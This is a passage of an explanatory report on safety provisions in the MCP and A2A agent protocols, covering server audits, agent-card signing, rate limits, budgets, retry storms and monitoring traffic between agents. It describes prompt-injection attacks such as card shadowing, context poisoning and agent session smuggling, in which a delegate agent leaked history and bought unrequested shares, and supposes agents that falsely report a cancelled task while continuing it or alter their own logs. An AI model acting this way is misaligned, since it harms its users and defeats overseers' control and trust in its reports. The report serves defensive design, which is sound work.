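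*Exposed by Design* (2026) searched eleven sources, including code repositories and internet scanners, and confirmed 640 production servers. An audit of 414 of these in July 2026, using 34 test modules, found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some let an attacker insert database commands, which input validation should prevent. Across the confirmed servers, 687 tool instances could run commands on the underlying machine without access controls. The specification requires both input validation and access control, so servers with either flaw violated it.

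The same study found that 91.8 per cent of audited servers lacked OAuth. This is consistent with the 40.55 per cent in the May study, because a server without OAuth may still require a password or an access key. The samples also differ. The audit covered about 2 per cent of the more than 21,000 server instances detectable on the public internet, and neither study measured servers inside company networks.

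*Exposed by Design* also reports that 41.6 per cent of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between consecutive measurement runs. The researchers see this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but short-lived experiments or changes of address could also explain it. Whatever the cause, a blocklist of server addresses would go out of date quickly.

New rules also take time to reach the software in use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 8,401 projects from six major markets and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. An abandoned server will probably never receive the July 2026 changes. Only 27.9 per cent of clients had adopted the newer method of connecting over the web, although MCP had deprecated the old one in March 2025. The study also found that many servers depend on the same few software components, so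 one flaw can affect many of them at once.

All three studies collected their data before or during the month of the July release, so they cannot show whether servers built for the current version are safer.

### What the protocol leaves to implementers

MCP sets no numerical limits, provides no monitoring across the population and has no coordinated way to remove a bad server. The maintainers do not appear to have given a specific reason for any of these omissions, beyond a general design principle that the core protocol should provide only the minimum functionality, with further capabilities added as needed. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for enterprises among the maintainers' current priorities.

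A server must limit the rate of tool calls, but its operator sets the limit. A universal figure would be hard to justify, since a thousand price lookups may be harmless while a thousand orders are not. The rules on tools also leave open whether to count calls by token, user or company, and counting by token leaves the server open to Sybil attacks. Limiting the number of calls is also not enough when some use more resources than others. SecurityWeek describes an attacker who sends a single request to start a resource-intensive operation and then disconnects, which a limit on the number of requests would not stop.

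MCP's structure partly explains the lack of monitoring across servers. Each server has access only to the calls it receives, and each host only to the activity of its own agents, so neither can detect a pattern that spans many companies. The July version documents a common way to attach trace identifiers to requests, so that separate systems can match their records of the same job. This helps only if operators keep those records and agree to share them.

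The July version also removed sessions, which used to link a client's successive requests to the same server. The maintainers did this to make servers more reliable and easier to scale. Servers that need to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now issue an identifier that the agent sends back each time. Servers must not treat this identifier as proof of who is calling, because anyone who guessed it could then take over the basket. Maxim Zavodchik of the security company Akamai told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them.

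Removing a bad server is easiest within one organisation. An optional MCP extension lets a company control access centrally through its identity provider, the system that manages employees' logins, so an administrator could cut off a malicious server for every agent the extension covers. MCP has no message for telling hosts at other organisations to stop using a server. A company that discovers the poisoned price tool can disconnect its own agents and report the server to the registry, but every other host operator has to learn of the problem and act separately.

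## Safety provisions in the Agent2Agent protocol

While MCP connects an agent to its tools, A2A lets the purchasing agent delegate the market research to a search agent at another company. The delegating agent is the client, and the agent that takes on the work is the server, or remote agent. If the search agent delegates work to a third agent, it is both a server to the purchasing agent and a client of the third agent.

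The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* had its first stable release, version 1.0, on 12 March 2026. It uses the capitalised MUST, SHOULD and MAY in the same way as MCP. It treats agents as ordinary business applications and relies on established web security. Its protections are therefore strongest against threats that any website faces, such as eavesdropping and unauthorised access, and weaker against text that misleads a model.

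### Finding an agent and checking its card

Every A2A server MUST make available an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, version, skills and web addresses, and can state how callers should log in. The purchasing agent can fetch the card from a fixed path on the search company's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, look it up in a catalogue or receive it from its own operator. A2A has no standard registry, so each company chooses which catalogues to trust, and nobody can remove a malicious agent from all of them at once.

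The card contains only what the provider chooses to put in it. The provider describes the agent's skills in free text, with tags and examples, and the protocol includes no test of whether the agent has them. The field for the organisation behind the agent is optional, so a valid card need not name anyone responsible.

Providers MAY sign their cards. A client checks a signature in four steps:

1. It removes the signature itself and certain fields that hold only default values.
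2. It puts the rest into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that both sides work from the same bytes.
3. It gets the public key, either from a web address given with the signature or from its own store of trusted keys.
4. It checks the signature against those bytes.

The last step fails if someone has changed the address where the client should send its tasks. It can also fail for a genuine card if the two sides' software removes different fields.

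The source of the key matters most, because an attacker can write a card in the search company's name, sign it with a new key and give the web address where that key is stored. The signature would be valid, so the client can detect the fraud only if it already knows which key or website belongs to the search company. Even a company with a genuine key can run an incompetent or dishonest agent, so *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developers' guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, separates checking a signature from deciding whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

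Signing an Agent Card is optional, and clients SHOULD, but are not required to, verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Two agents can therefore follow every mandatory rule without ever using a signature.

### Logging in and sending the task

The purchasing agent gets its credentials outside A2A, for example through OAuth, and attaches them to every request. The server MUST check each request against the login requirements on its card, and MUST show callers only the tasks they have permission to see. But a card doesn't have to list any login requirements, so a server can be open to anonymous callers.

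The A2A Protocol specification requires both sides to encrypt their connection in production. It recommends, but does not require, that the client check the server's certificate before sending data, to confirm that it has reached the intended website.

A2A relies on the login system to establish identity. Its messages have no dedicated field for the principal (the person or organization an agent acts for) or the delegation chain, so an agent receiving a request learns only what the credentials show, unless both sides agree on an extension.

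When the purchasing agent sends its request, the server can either open a task with a unique identifier or reply directly. A direct reply suits a quick question, but it gives the client no task to follow or cancel. The protocol allows servers to recognise repeated messages but does not require it. If the purchasing agent loses the connection after sending an order and sends it again, the supplier may therefore ship the hardware twice.

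The server MUST validate the parameters of each request. The specification's security notes also require implementations to sanitise user-provided content to prevent injection attacks, but give no method. As with MCP, checking a message's format does not detect prompt injection.

### Following the task through its states

A task is always in one of nine states, which the A2A Protocol specification defines.

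| State | Meaning | Client's options |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The server has accepted the task or is working on it | Wait, ask for an update or request cancellation |
| Input required, authorisation required | The task needs information or permission | Respond, refuse or request cancellation |
| Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | The task has ended and accepts no more messages | Examine any result or start a new task |
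| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Ask again |

The client can ask for the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the server a web address to notify. The server MUST send events in the order they occurred and try at least once to deliver each notification. These rules cover delivery but not accuracy, so "completed" means only that the search agent reports success, even if its shortlist is wrong or it never opened the price database.

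The record can also have gaps. A client that loses its connection may miss status messages, and the server need not keep every message in the task's history. A company that might later have to investigate a purchase therefore needs its own log of what its agent sent and received.

The authorisation state gives a person a chance to intervene. If the search agent needs access to a paid database, it can pause the task and explain what it needs. The purchasing agent may then pause its own task and pass the request back up the delegation chain to its principal. Credentials SHOULD then go straight to the search agent through a separate secure channel. Every agent along the way could read credentials sent inside A2A messages unless the sender encrypted them.

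The search agent may resume work as soon as it receives the credential, without another message from the client, so a client with no open connection may not notice that work has resumed. Ghumare, who read the specification in August 2026, writes that an agent also must not treat the pause itself as permission, or assume that a credential granted during one pause covers later messages on the same task.

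### Cancelling the task

A client requests cancellation by sending the task's identifier to the server, which attempts to stop the work and returns the task's updated state. The A2A Protocol specification does not guarantee success, because the task may already have ended or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. The server has no deadline and does not have to prove that the work has stopped.

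According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a technical reference for developers, the client should expect no more updates after a task is successfully cancelled. A dishonest agent can therefore report the task as cancelled but keep working on it, and the lack of updates won't alert the client.

To avoid leaking information, servers SHOULD NOT distinguish between a task that does not exist and one that the caller may not access. A second cancellation request can also return "task not found" if the server has already cancelled and deleted the task. Hiding the difference protects other customers' privacy, but during an emergency the purchasing company cannot tell from this error whether the work has stopped or its access has lapsed.

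A cancellation request covers only one task. If the search agent has delegated part of the work, the specification does not require it to cancel that part too. Cancellation also does not reverse an order already placed. The specification advises servers to watch for unusual patterns such as excessive cancellations, so a company that cancels hundreds of tasks during an incident could trigger its suppliers' alarms.

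The company has more reliable options that do not require the remote search agent to cooperate. It can revoke the tokens it issued, block traffic to the agent and withhold payment. These measures do not stop work that the agent can continue without the company's systems.

### Why agents do not have to reveal their internal state

A2A assumes that agents are opaque. They exchange tasks and results but do not have to disclose their plans, memory, model or tools. A copy of the project's introductory file gives security and protecting intellectual property as reasons. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* adds that opacity fits the usual client-server security model, in which neither side has direct access to the other's resources.

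In the purchase, opacity lets the two agents negotiate without revealing the supplier's lowest acceptable price or the buyer's full budget. It also makes the protocol easier to adopt, because the agents need to agree only on the format of tasks and messages. They can run on different models and software, and either company can replace its model without asking the other.

The drawback is that neither company can inspect what it relies on. The purchasing agent cannot check whether the search agent consulted the databases it cites, passed the specification to a subcontractor or recently switched to a weaker model. The card has a version number, but the provider decides when to change it. If the shortlist favours one manufacturer, the purchasing company cannot easily tell whether the cause was a poisoned review or a hidden commission.

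Mandatory disclosure would not fully solve this problem, because a dishonest agent could invent a plausible plan, just as it can falsely report a task as completed. Disclosure helps only if someone can verify it, such as an auditor with access to the provider's systems. A2A extensions could carry evidence for this verification, and a server can mark an extension as required, but the core protocol does not require such evidence. The problem is smaller under singular governance, where one organisation holds both agents' logs.

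### Threat analyses and demonstrated attacks

Published analyses of A2A focus particularly on the agent card. Ghumare reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, used its MAESTRO threat-modelling framework and ranked spoofed cards and weak server identity as the top risks in the agent-framework layer. The security company Palo Alto Networks described two attacks that use the card. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where the agent receives tasks. In context poisoning, an attacker puts a prompt injection in the card's descriptions or examples, similar to tool poisoning in MCP.

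A client that knows the genuine provider's key can detect a shadow card, because the attacker cannot sign the new address with that key. Signatures do not prevent context poisoning if the provider itself is malicious.

A card can also mislead without containing any instructions. In *Agent In the Middle* (2025), the security company Trustwave wrote a card that exaggerated a rogue agent's abilities. The model that assigned tasks relied on the descriptions in the cards and chose the rogue agent for every request. A marketplace could instead rank agents by their past results.

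Attacks can continue after the client has chosen an agent. Palo Alto Networks' *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2025) demonstrated an attack called agent session smuggling. A financial assistant delegated research to a malicious agent, which sent it extra instructions during their back-and-forth on the task. In one demonstration, the assistant disclosed its conversation history and information about its tools. In another, it bought shares that the user had not asked for. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but do not establish how often it succeeds. Encryption and a valid login would not have helped, because the flaw is in how the client's model treats messages from another agent.

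Requiring the user to approve each purchase would have stopped the share order if the approval request had gone directly to the user. Louck, Stulman and Dvir apply a similar idea to sensitive data in *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025). They propose explicit consent steps, short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and a direct channel between the user and the service for data such as payment details. They tested the design with prompt injections meant to extract sensitive data, and reported substantially less leakage with little added delay.

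The direct channel is the easiest part to justify, because an agent cannot leak a card number it never receives. But it makes the agent less autonomous, because the user or the user's device must take part in each sensitive step. The researchers tested their own proposal against a pre-1.0 version of A2A, so their results do not measure how much it would improve the current protocol.

### The A2AS proposal

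A2AS is a security framework for AI agents and other applications built on language models. Despite its name, it is not part of the A2A standard. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues introduced it in *A2AS* (2025) and compared its intended role to that of HTTPS, which secures web traffic. It combines five measures, whose initials spell BASIC.

| Measure | How it works | In the purchase | What it depends on |
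|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour certificates | Declare what an agent may do, so that software can block everything else | The search agent may read prices but not place orders | Software outside the model |
| Authenticated prompts | Let software check where a prompt came from and whether anyone has altered it | A changed budget fails the check | Software outside the model |
| Security boundaries | Mark untrusted text with tags | Tags surround each product review | The model respecting the tags |
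| In-context defences | Add security instructions to the model's input | The model should ignore commands found in reviews | The model following the instructions |
| Codified policies | Add the application's own rules to the model's input | The agent must not share supplier contracts | The model following the rules |

The last column matters because a prompt injection tries to change which instructions the model follows. Ordinary software that enforces a certificate can still block an order after the model has accepted the attacker's instructions. Tags and written rules work only if the model follows them, so a successful injection can defeat them.

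The 2025 paper describes the framework and argues for its potential, but does not measure how many attacks it stops. Tests of spotlighting, a related technique that marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, suggest caution. Hines and colleagues, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), found that it reduced the share of successful attacks from more than 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. Nasr and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), tested twelve defences, including spotlighting, against attacks adapted to each one and reported attack success rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

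These results weaken the case for A2AS's three model-dependent measures as protection against a determined attacker, although they are not tests of A2AS itself. The measures may still stop careless or automated attacks, and they take little effort to add. The certificates look more robust, but when the agents belong to separate companies, the purchasing company can read the search agent's certificate but cannot see whether the search company's software enforces it.

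### Governance and adoption

Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members of the project. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. According to Ghumare, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP, on 17 August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirms that the foundation accepted it as a "Growth Stage" project.

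The move places both protocols under one foundation, which could make it easier to coordinate changes that affect both. An agent may receive a task through A2A and carry it out with MCP tools, but developers still instrument the two protocols separately, so tracing one job across both takes extra work. The foundation oversees the standard but not the agents that use it, and joining it gives nobody the power to stop a remote agent.

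The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported A2A. The same month, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported support from more than 100 technology companies. The two may have counted different groups, and neither figure measures how many organisations run A2A agents.

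Product support is firmer evidence that companies can use the protocol. The A2A Protocol announcement lists built-in support from Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft, and production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support for version 1.0 in its Agent Framework for .NET, both for calling remote agents and for hosting them. These claims come from organisations that promote or sell the technology, and they do not include how many tasks pass between companies.

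Safety provisions in the new version also reach users gradually. The JavaScript software kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification, and Ghumare notes that the project's six language kits do not update together. Software kits can support both 1.0 and the older 0.3, which keeps existing agents working during the transition. But the exact procedure for signing and checking cards arrived only with 1.0, so a company that depends on signatures has to confirm that the other party's software supports them. None of the adoption figures measure how many published cards are signed or how many clients check signatures.

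## Rate limits, budgets and charges on agent activity

MCP requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls but lets each operator choose the limit and what to count. A poorly chosen limit can stop one faulty agent and still let thousands of well-behaved agents overload the same service.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, which holds at most *B* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*. These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens that agents use to log in. Each action removes one token, and when the bucket is empty, the service refuses the next action or makes it wait.

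In any period *t*, an agent can take at most *B* + *rt* actions, because the bucket holds at most *B* tokens at the start and at most *rt* more arrive during the period. With *B* = 20 and *r* = 60 a minute, a search agent that has been idle can send 80 price queries in its first minute and 3,620 in its first hour. The capacity *B* limits the size of a burst, and *r* limits the long-run average rate.

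A simpler counter that resets every minute allows larger bursts. An agent could send 60 queries in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The token bucket would let through only about 20 of those 120 queries.

Actions can also use different numbers of tokens. A price lookup might use one and a full database export 50, so an agent cannot overload the service with a few resource-intensive requests.

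### Whose activity to count

Suppose 10,000 search agents use a price database that can handle 100,000 calls a minute. If each agent may send 60 calls a minute, together they can send the database 600,000, six times its capacity, without any agent exceeding its limit. Cutting the limit to ten calls each would prevent the overload, but on a quiet day with 500 active agents, 95 per cent of the capacity would go unused.

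Operators can instead count activity at several levels, each of which covers a different problem.

| Limit applies to | In the purchase | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | A search agent may send 60 queries a minute | One faulty agent flooding the database | Many agents that each stay within the limit |
| Each principal | All the company's agents share 600 queries a minute | A company gaining capacity by starting more agents | Many companies arriving at once, or one company posing as several |
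| Each resource | The database accepts 100,000 queries a minute in total | Overload of that database | A heavy user crowding out everyone else |
| The whole population | The marketplace allows a million actions a minute | Overload of systems that all the agents share | Overload of a single database, or activity outside the marketplace |

A service can combine these limits by requiring a token from every relevant bucket before it accepts a call. If the service runs on ten machines, they must share one count, or a caller could get ten times its limit by spreading its calls across them.

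The limit on the resource protects the service, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the capacity. One method, max-min fairness, gives everyone an equal share, then splits whatever some don't need equally among those who want more. If three companies want 10,000, 60,000 and 80,000 calls a minute from the database and the limit is 100,000, the first gets all 10,000 and the others get 45,000 each.

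Fair sharing does not have to reduce throughput much. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) measures fairness by how much an agent's work slows down when it shares hardware instead of running alone. Its scheduler, Duru, improved this measure for the worst-affected agents by 44.4 per cent on average, while total throughput ranged from 91.8 to 127.4 per cent of the baseline. But this fairness is between agents, not between the principals they act for, so a company with more agents still gets a larger share.

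The governance tier determines who can set each limit. An organisation can apply all four limits to its own agents, and a marketplace can apply them to its members. In an open environment, nobody can count the whole population, so the limits each service sets on its own capacity are the most dependable.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Delegation can multiply the load. Suppose the purchasing agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and this continues through five levels of sub-agents. Including the purchasing agent, the levels contain 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 agents, for a total of 364. If each agent has its own allowance of 60 calls a minute, a single order can produce 21,840 calls a minute. If each agent starts four sub-agents, the total rises to 1,365 agents.

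The rule that an agent can pass on only permissions it has does not prevent this. Three sub-agents can all hold permission to read prices without any harm, but if each inherits permission to spend up to $20,000, together they can spend $60,000. Agents can copy permissions, but they have to divide budgets. If an agent with budget *b* keeps *b*<sub>0</sub> and gives its *n* sub-agents *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>n</sub>, the rule is:

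*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *b*

When every agent follows this rule, the whole tree can never spend more than the original budget, however many agents it contains.

Dividing a call budget into fixed shares can leave one sub-agent with hundreds of unused calls while another runs out. A shared budget avoids this, but one faulty sub-agent can use it all up, and each call has to wait for a check that enough budget remains. If a sub-agent belongs to another company, that company also has to keep to the budget it receives.

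A depth limit restricts how many times agents can pass a task on. Each delegation record includes the number of hops left, and an agent that receives a zero cannot delegate further. A limit of two would reduce the 364 agents to 13. However, a depth limit does not restrict how many sub-agents each agent can create, so the purchasing agent could still start a thousand directly. A cap on how many agents each principal may have running limits the total whether it comes from repeated delegation or from one agent starting many others, and a token bucket for creating agents slows sudden growth.

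Operating systems use a similar cap to stop a fork bomb, a program that keeps copying itself until the computer fails. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) applies this and other operating-system ideas to coding agents that share one account with a model provider. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when an agent creates others too quickly, the marketplace should automatically impose strict quotas on that agent's resources.

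Any of these limits can also interrupt useful work. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through a purchase may leave an order that nobody is tracking. HiveMind warns an agent at 85 per cent of its budget, then saves its state and stops it at 100 per cent. A purchasing agent would also need a small reserve to cancel or hand over unfinished orders.

### Loops that stay below the limit

Some runaway activity is too slow for a rate limit to catch. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a small group of agents fail. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, could run commands freely, and shared a chat server with people and other agents. The agents had some supervision, since people initiated most of their actions.

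The looping tests began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It then emerged that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers decided to try to cause a real loop, and made four attempts:

1. They asked an agent to watch its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
2. They changed the task so that each check altered the file the agent was watching. The agent started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.
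3. They had two agents compare notes on their projects. One mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but the conversation ended after about six minutes.
4. They told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 model tokens, the units of text in which providers measure usage.

The nine-day exchange averaged fewer than five tokens a minute, so no practical rate limit would have stopped it, though a total budget or an expiry date could have. The background scripts are harder to control because they can run indefinitely without using any tokens, so the operator has to limit processes on the machine itself.

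In another test, a researcher sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after ten of them. A cap on the total size of messages would have helped far more than a cap on their number. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their results can't be used to estimate how common the failures are. They also did not repeat the tests with limits in place.

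### Retry storms

When an overloaded service rejects a call, the agent usually tries again. If 10,000 agents receive an error at the same moment and each waits exactly one second before retrying, their calls arrive together and overload the service again, which is known as a retry storm.

Retries multiply when agents delegate tasks. Suppose a purchasing agent delegates to a search agent, which delegates to a retrieval agent, and each makes up to four attempts at its task. One failing database query can then become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries. If only the retrieval agent retries, the maximum is four.

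The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, which means using random delays that lengthen with each retry. Before retry *k*, counting from zero, the agent picks a random wait between 0 and *d* × 2<sup>k</sup> seconds, up to some maximum. With *d* = 1, the fourth retry spreads 10,000 calls over eight seconds, or about 1,250 a second. A database that can handle 100,000 calls a minute, or about 1,667 a second, can therefore recover. The random part has to grow with the delay. If every agent waited eight seconds plus a random fraction of a second, all 10,000 calls would still arrive within one second.

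In April 2026, three of eleven coding agents sharing an account failed, each after using about 45,000 tokens. Agyemang and colleagues then built HiveMind, a gateway that limits how many calls are in progress and retries failed calls centrally, so the agents do not all retry at once. The limit rises gradually while responses are fast and halves when they become slow or fail.

The tests of HiveMind mainly used simulated agents and a simulated provider. In tests with ten or more agents, 72 to 100 per cent of the agents failed without HiveMind, and 0 to 18 per cent failed with it. Retrying mattered most. In an eleven-agent test, seven agents failed when HiveMind ran without retries, and nine failed when it only capped the number of simultaneous calls.

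This is one of the few measured tests of limits on a group of agents. However, the full system lost two of eleven agents in one run and none in another, so small differences between versions mean little. The tests did not isolate the effect of budgets or compare HiveMind with agents that retry on their own after random delays. In tests with real models on local servers, no agents failed with or without HiveMind, because those servers queued the calls themselves.

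Agents can also synchronise without sharing a timer. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents chose between a server that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten whose requests failed all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then switched back. This happened in all twelve groups. The work finished sooner when the agents could not see the counts.

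In a later test, nine agents competed for the same eight places. After they learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure, four of the five models sent nearly all their requests there and completed about six jobs. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a different random number without explaining what it was for. The average number of completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When every agent in a group received the same number, the averages were only 5.12 and 5.50, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the larger server every time, whatever number it received.

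Telling agents how to use the numbers gave mixed results. When a rule assigned every agent to a server, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. When a rule assigned only some agents and let the rest choose, Luna's average fell from 6.25 to 5.25. Having ordinary software pick the random delay or server therefore seems safer than relying on the model. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's reasoning alone is not enough to allocate critical resources safely, and recommends hybrid designs.

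### Charges and delays instead of caps

Charging for calls lets each principal decide which ones are worth paying for, whereas a cap gives every agent the same allowance regardless of what its calls are worth. Tomašev and colleagues propose charging for the costs an action imposes on others, an approach economists call a Pigouvian tax.

The proposal's main example is a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone's searches less accurate and more expensive. The database would charge a fee for each new entry based on its similarity to existing ones. An agent would pay a high fee to add text that was 95 per cent redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. According to the proposal, redundancy can be useful, and the fee would need a different measure of value for each kind of problem. A second report of a price, for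 instance, may be valuable because it confirms the first.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest very small taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on taxes on financial transactions. These would discourage behaviour that costs the sender almost nothing, such as flooding a supplier with offers or constantly checking a price. At a tenth of a cent per message, an ordinary negotiation of 50 messages would cost five cents, while a million offers would cost $1,000. They note that such taxes have drawbacks. One is that the taxes would penalise useful checks, such as asking several suppliers to confirm a delivery date.

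Mandatory delays before market actions slow agents down without charging them money. The American stock exchange IEX, for example, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. An agent marketplace could hold each order for a second, which would leave time to check it against the buyer's limits. A fixed delay would not reduce a surge of orders, because they would all arrive together a second later, but random delays would spread them out.

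The marketplace could also collect orders over a short period and process them together, as Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed for stock markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). If thousands of purchasing agents ordered at once from a supplier that had just cut its price, the supplier could see the total demand before accepting any orders. Rich and poor buyers would wait equally long, though the delay would hurt those with urgent orders most.

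Charges allocate capacity efficiently even when the operator does not know what each call is worth. If the price database charges one cent per query, principals will not send queries that are worth less than that to them. But willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A thousand queries would cost $10, which is trivial for a company buying $20,000 servers but a third of the purchase price for someone buying a $30 kettle. A free allowance for each principal, with charges only above it, would protect small users as long as nobody could collect several allowances under false identities.

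The right price is hard to find. If it is too high, it discourages useful activity, and if it is below the cost to others, part of the harm remains unpriced, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. That cost also changes with demand, since an extra query may barely delay other users at night but delay them greatly during a surge. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a request spends in the system is 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the rate at which the service can process requests and *λ* is the rate at which they arrive. Requests therefore take 50 times as long on average at 99 per cent of capacity as at 50 per cent.

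An operator could adjust the charge continuously, so that each agent pays for the current effect of its choice on others. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) identifies two problems with this kind of charge. The operator has to observe what the whole population is doing, which is rarely possible in an open environment. Even with this information, the population can settle into a stable pattern that is worse than the best one available.

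Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) helps explain when a cap is the better choice despite its inefficiency. If harm rises steeply beyond some point, as with a database that fails above 100,000 calls a minute, a small error in the price can do a lot of damage, so a cap is safer. A charge can work better when harm grows gradually, as when duplicate entries slowly make the database's searches worse, because it leaves more room for high-value activity. An operator can also use both, charging for calls below the cap.

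### Whether agents restrain themselves

Imposed limits would matter less if agents shared resources sensibly without them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below five tons, it collapses.

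Across this and two equivalent scenarios, most of the fifteen models tested never sustained the resource for the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3 per cent of runs, and many of the weaker models exhausted it in the first month. The agents did significantly better when reminded what would happen if everyone took too much. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes this reminder as a statement that the stock will shrink next month if everyone exceeds the sustainable amount.

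Cooperation was also fragile. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer whose goal was to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. A public service cannot rely on such persuasion, because it may keep receiving newcomers that never discuss anything.

These results come from 2024 models, and newer ones have been tested mainly in altered versions of the game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs seven units of fish per round and permanently leaves the game if it runs out. Some groups could also write binding rules as short programs and vote on them, and they most often proposed catch limits.

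When fish were plentiful, 52.5 per cent of groups without rules completed all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75 per cent of groups that could make rules. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. The extra requirement to eat also means these figures cannot show how much models have improved since 2024. Better reasoning does not guarantee restraint. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites the SanctSim experiment, in which models built for reasoning contributed less to a common pool and more often avoided the cost of punishing others who contributed little.

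Rule-making helped little when the lake could not feed everyone, because a catch limit can reduce waste but cannot increase the supply. In the harshest version, no group without rules avoided starvation, and only 2.5 per cent of groups with rules did. Giving the groups a reserve of 100 units, which they could distribute by passing a rule, raised that share to 27.5 per cent.

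## Monitoring traffic between agents

A rate limit does not stop a poisoned review, because the search agent needs only one message to pass it to the purchasing agent. To catch that message, someone has to record the traffic between the agents and notice that something in it is wrong.

### What operators can record and where

Four kinds of data are useful for monitoring: the text that agents exchange, message metadata, tool calls and changes to shared files. Metadata includes each message's sender, recipient, time and size. Tool calls show what an agent did, such as which order it placed. Changes to shared files matter because agents can influence one another through them without sending messages, as they did in the AI Village.

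Which of these an operator can record depends on the observation point.

| Observation point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Messages, tool calls and the model's written reasoning | Activity of other companies' agents |
| Gateway | Messages and tool calls that pass through it | Traffic that takes another route |
| Platform | Its members' transactions and changes to the files it hosts | Anything that happens elsewhere |
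| Network | Addresses, timing and volume | The content of encrypted messages |

The agent's own software gives the fullest record but the easiest to falsify, because an agent that gains control of its machine may be able to change the log. A gateway keeps its log out of the agent's reach, but it records only what passes through it, so the company also has to block every other route between the purchasing agent and its suppliers.

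Operators can compare records from different points. If the gateway logged an order that is missing from the purchasing agent's log, the agent's log is incomplete or has been altered. Such comparisons are harder across companies. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that a human supervisor may see only the final output while another party controls the logs of the steps that led to it.

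### Tags that follow data from agent to agent

An origin tag records where a piece of data came from. Software outside the model attaches the tag when the data enters the system, and everything that an agent produces from the data inherits it. If an output *y* depends on inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, its set of tags *T* is:

*T*(*y*) = *T*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *T*(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

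In the purchasing example, the product review carries the tag "public website". The search agent's summary inherits the tag, and so does any order that the purchasing agent bases on the summary. The company can require human approval for every order with that tag. This rule works even if the attacker's wording looks harmless, because it depends only on the source. After an incident, investigators can use the tag to find everything the poisoned review may have influenced.

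But nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a language model's output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so once the search agent has opened one review, everything it writes afterwards carries the tag, and soon nearly every order needs approval. An operator can reduce this problem by having a separate agent read the reviews and return only a rating from one to five. This leaves no room for instructions, although the rating may be false.

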